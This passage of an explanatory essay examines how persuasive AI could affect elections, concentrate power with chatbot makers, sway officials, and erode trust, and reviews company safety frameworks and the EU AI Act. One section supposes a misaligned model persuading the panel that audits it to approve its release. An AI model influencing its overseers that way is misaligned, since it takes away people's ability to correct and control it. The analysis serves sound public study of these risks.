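In the eight-week experiment, the covertly persuasive assistant shifted voting intentions by an estimated 1 point across all its users, though the estimate was very imprecise. If half of all voters used such an assistant and shifted that much, the result would move by half a point, as much as if 2.4% of voters had an openly persuasive conversation. But only about half of American adults use chatbots of any kind, so one company would need nearly the whole market, and voters would have to be as easy to sway on the issue as they are on basic income.

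In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that persuasive AI could also concentrate power in two ways. If only some campaigns, corporations or states can get the best systems, they gain an advantage over rivals who may have a stronger case or more talented advocates. If everyone has access, the companies that supply the systems gain the advantage, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

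The referendum shows why equal access doesn't remove the second danger. When both campaigns use the same chatbot to talk to the same number of voters, the net effect is zero. If the company that makes the chatbot stops it from arguing for the no side, the net effect of each conversation goes back up to 21 points, even though the company itself has never spoken to a voter. The company could present that decision as an ordinary safety rule. Some refusals do follow from such rules, as when GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories.

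A company's power would depend on how easily the no campaign could find another model. A monopoly would probably be hard to keep, since the British researchers trained a small downloadable model to persuade, although the newest commercial models may remain more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also give reasons why the technology might spread power instead. A small charity could argue its case as well as a rich one, and people might learn more from a detailed conversation than from a slogan. Whether they are better informed depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the advertisement or leaflet it replaces. In the experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

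Simon and Hackenburg disagree less than it might seem. Simon focuses mainly on general elections, where reach and competition limit what a chatbot can do. Hackenburg and colleagues also consider fundraising and lobbying, where the audience may be small and one side may have no organized opponent. They accept that campaigns would struggle to reproduce a 14-minute conversation outside a paid survey.

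### Persuading officials or the people who oversee AI

Some decisions depend on only a few people. A lobbying firm could use AI to persuade the members of a planning committee, or a foreign government could use it to persuade a minister's adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system whose goals differ from its developers' goals might itself influence the people who audit it.

Suppose a panel of five votes 3 to 2 against releasing a new model, and the model can talk to all three opponents before a final vote. Converting one of them is enough to reverse the result. If it has a 10% chance of converting each opponent, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold firm is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that the panel approves the release. That is alarming, even though the same success rate would be useless in a national election without mass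 reach. It also matters less here if the persuasive effect fades, since it has to last only until the vote, and a release may be hard to undo.

In the British experiments, 48% of opponents supported the policy after talking to the AI, but that figure shouldn't be used to estimate how often an AI would persuade an auditor. The participants were discussing public policy in a paid survey and had nothing to lose by agreeing. An auditor knows that the speaker is an AI, can check its claims and may have to defend the decision to colleagues. But an auditor may also rely on the model every day and need its help to understand the disputed evidence.

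Knowing about an issue offers some protection against AI persuasion, though perhaps not much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants at the 25th percentile of knowledge about the issue and 5.4 points among those at the 75th. Because these figures compare AI with human persuaders, they don't show how far the AI moved well-informed people. Knowing about housing policy is also much less than professional expertise.

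Oversight teams could also restrict how a model argues. But when the British researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it matched the coached debaters, so an auditor would still face a model as persuasive as a champion debater. A stricter safeguard would be to ask the model for a written case and have a second team check each claim, but none of these experiments tested that.

An operation can also reach an official indirectly. In the same October report, OpenAI described Russian operatives who said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera. Bandera led Ukrainian nationalists before and during the Second World War, and his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR, at least one event took place, a Polish site covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested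 barring Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching operation it had found because a politician had responded in public. But the politician was on the Polish far right and is unlikely to have admired Bandera beforehand, so the operation probably mobilized someone by giving them an occasion to act on a view they already held. AI also played a small part. The operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in some they took credit for events they had not caused.

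### Losing trust without anyone changing sides

Simon thinks the greater danger is that people stop trusting governments, elections and the news. Ministries, parties and newspapers could all contribute to this by using AI carelessly, even when they mean well. It would be enough for people to believe that AI had made these institutions worse or that politicians were using it to rig elections. Simon stresses that this belief could do damage even if such meddling were rare.

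Some of the evidence fits. Democrats and Republicans both dismissed real footage as fake when it contradicted what they expected of a politician, and chatbots that can't recognize AI images won't help them tell real footage from fake. Simon also points out that people in many countries already dislike news organizations and governments using AI and expect it to make those institutions worse.

But an expectation that AI will harm the news doesn't show that trust has fallen as a result, and trust was already falling in many countries before chatbots existed. Other results point the opposite way. Chatbots lowered Republicans' confidence in false claims about the 2020 election, and people who used an AI voter guide became less hostile to the other party. Simon has good evidence that election results are fairly safe, but much less that trust is in danger. To test the claim about trust, researchers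 would have to follow the same people for years, as Lazarsfeld's interviewers did for months, and compare those who often encountered AI in public life with similar people who did not.

If Simon is right, exaggerated warnings about AI-rigged elections could add to the harm. A voter who hears that chatbots decided the last election has a reason to distrust the result, whether or not the claim is true. Simon also thinks elected leaders who ignore the law are a far bigger threat to democracy than persuasive AI.

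### What company frameworks and European law cover

AI companies publish frameworks describing which model abilities they test for and what they do if a model becomes dangerous. In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four risks in its first Preparedness Framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. It removed persuasion in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle persuasion through rules on how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

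The updated framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion arguably does not meet the last criterion, since most opinion change fades. But an election result or an auditor's decision to release a model can outlast the persuasion that produced it.

The change divided outside experts. One critic told Fortune (2025) that it was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous thought it reasonable, because persuasion is a vaguer risk than a biological attack and is hard to evaluate before release. The researcher is partly right, because no laboratory test can show how many people a campaign will reach. But the British experiments show that a laboratory can measure how far a model moves opinions. Several of them tested models that were already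 public, but that was the researchers' choice.

In May 2026, OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy Californian and European law. It lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. The framework sets out tiers of increasing danger for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where it calls the company's approach "exploratory". OpenAI prefers to monitor use after release. In August the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links this to cyberattacks, not persuasion.

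Monitoring focuses on behaviour and reach, and it did detect the invented journalists. It can't detect campaigns that run on downloaded models, and a company that slanted its own chatbot would be monitoring itself. The framework has no clear category for persuasion of overseers. Its section on loss of control covers models that deceive people or evade monitoring, but its tiers don't mention a model that openly persuades an auditor to change their mind.

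Google DeepMind took a different approach in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its threshold concerns models that could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. This is closer to what the persuasion experiments measure and could cover an attempt to influence officials, but it could miss a small slant that affects a very large number of users. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no persuasion threshold in 2025, and the company relied instead on usage rules that ban influence operations.

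The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this is likely to cause significant harm. Because the ban depends on behaviour and harm, it may not cover a chatbot that shifts opinions a little. It also may not cover one that persuades openly with accurate facts. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers of the most powerful models should assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, which is one reason OpenAI's framework includes it.

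None of these rules deals with a gradual loss of trust, which has no single incident to investigate. For influence operations, the Council on Foreign Relations wants AI companies to publish regular threat reports, as social media companies already do, because AI companies can see activity that platforms and governments may miss. These reports would help outsiders judge how many people an operation reached. To find out whether the articles by "Ervin B. Hoskins" persuaded anyone, researchers would still have to run an experiment like Goldstein and colleagues' study of Iranian and Russian propaganda, and record readers' views on the war beforehand.
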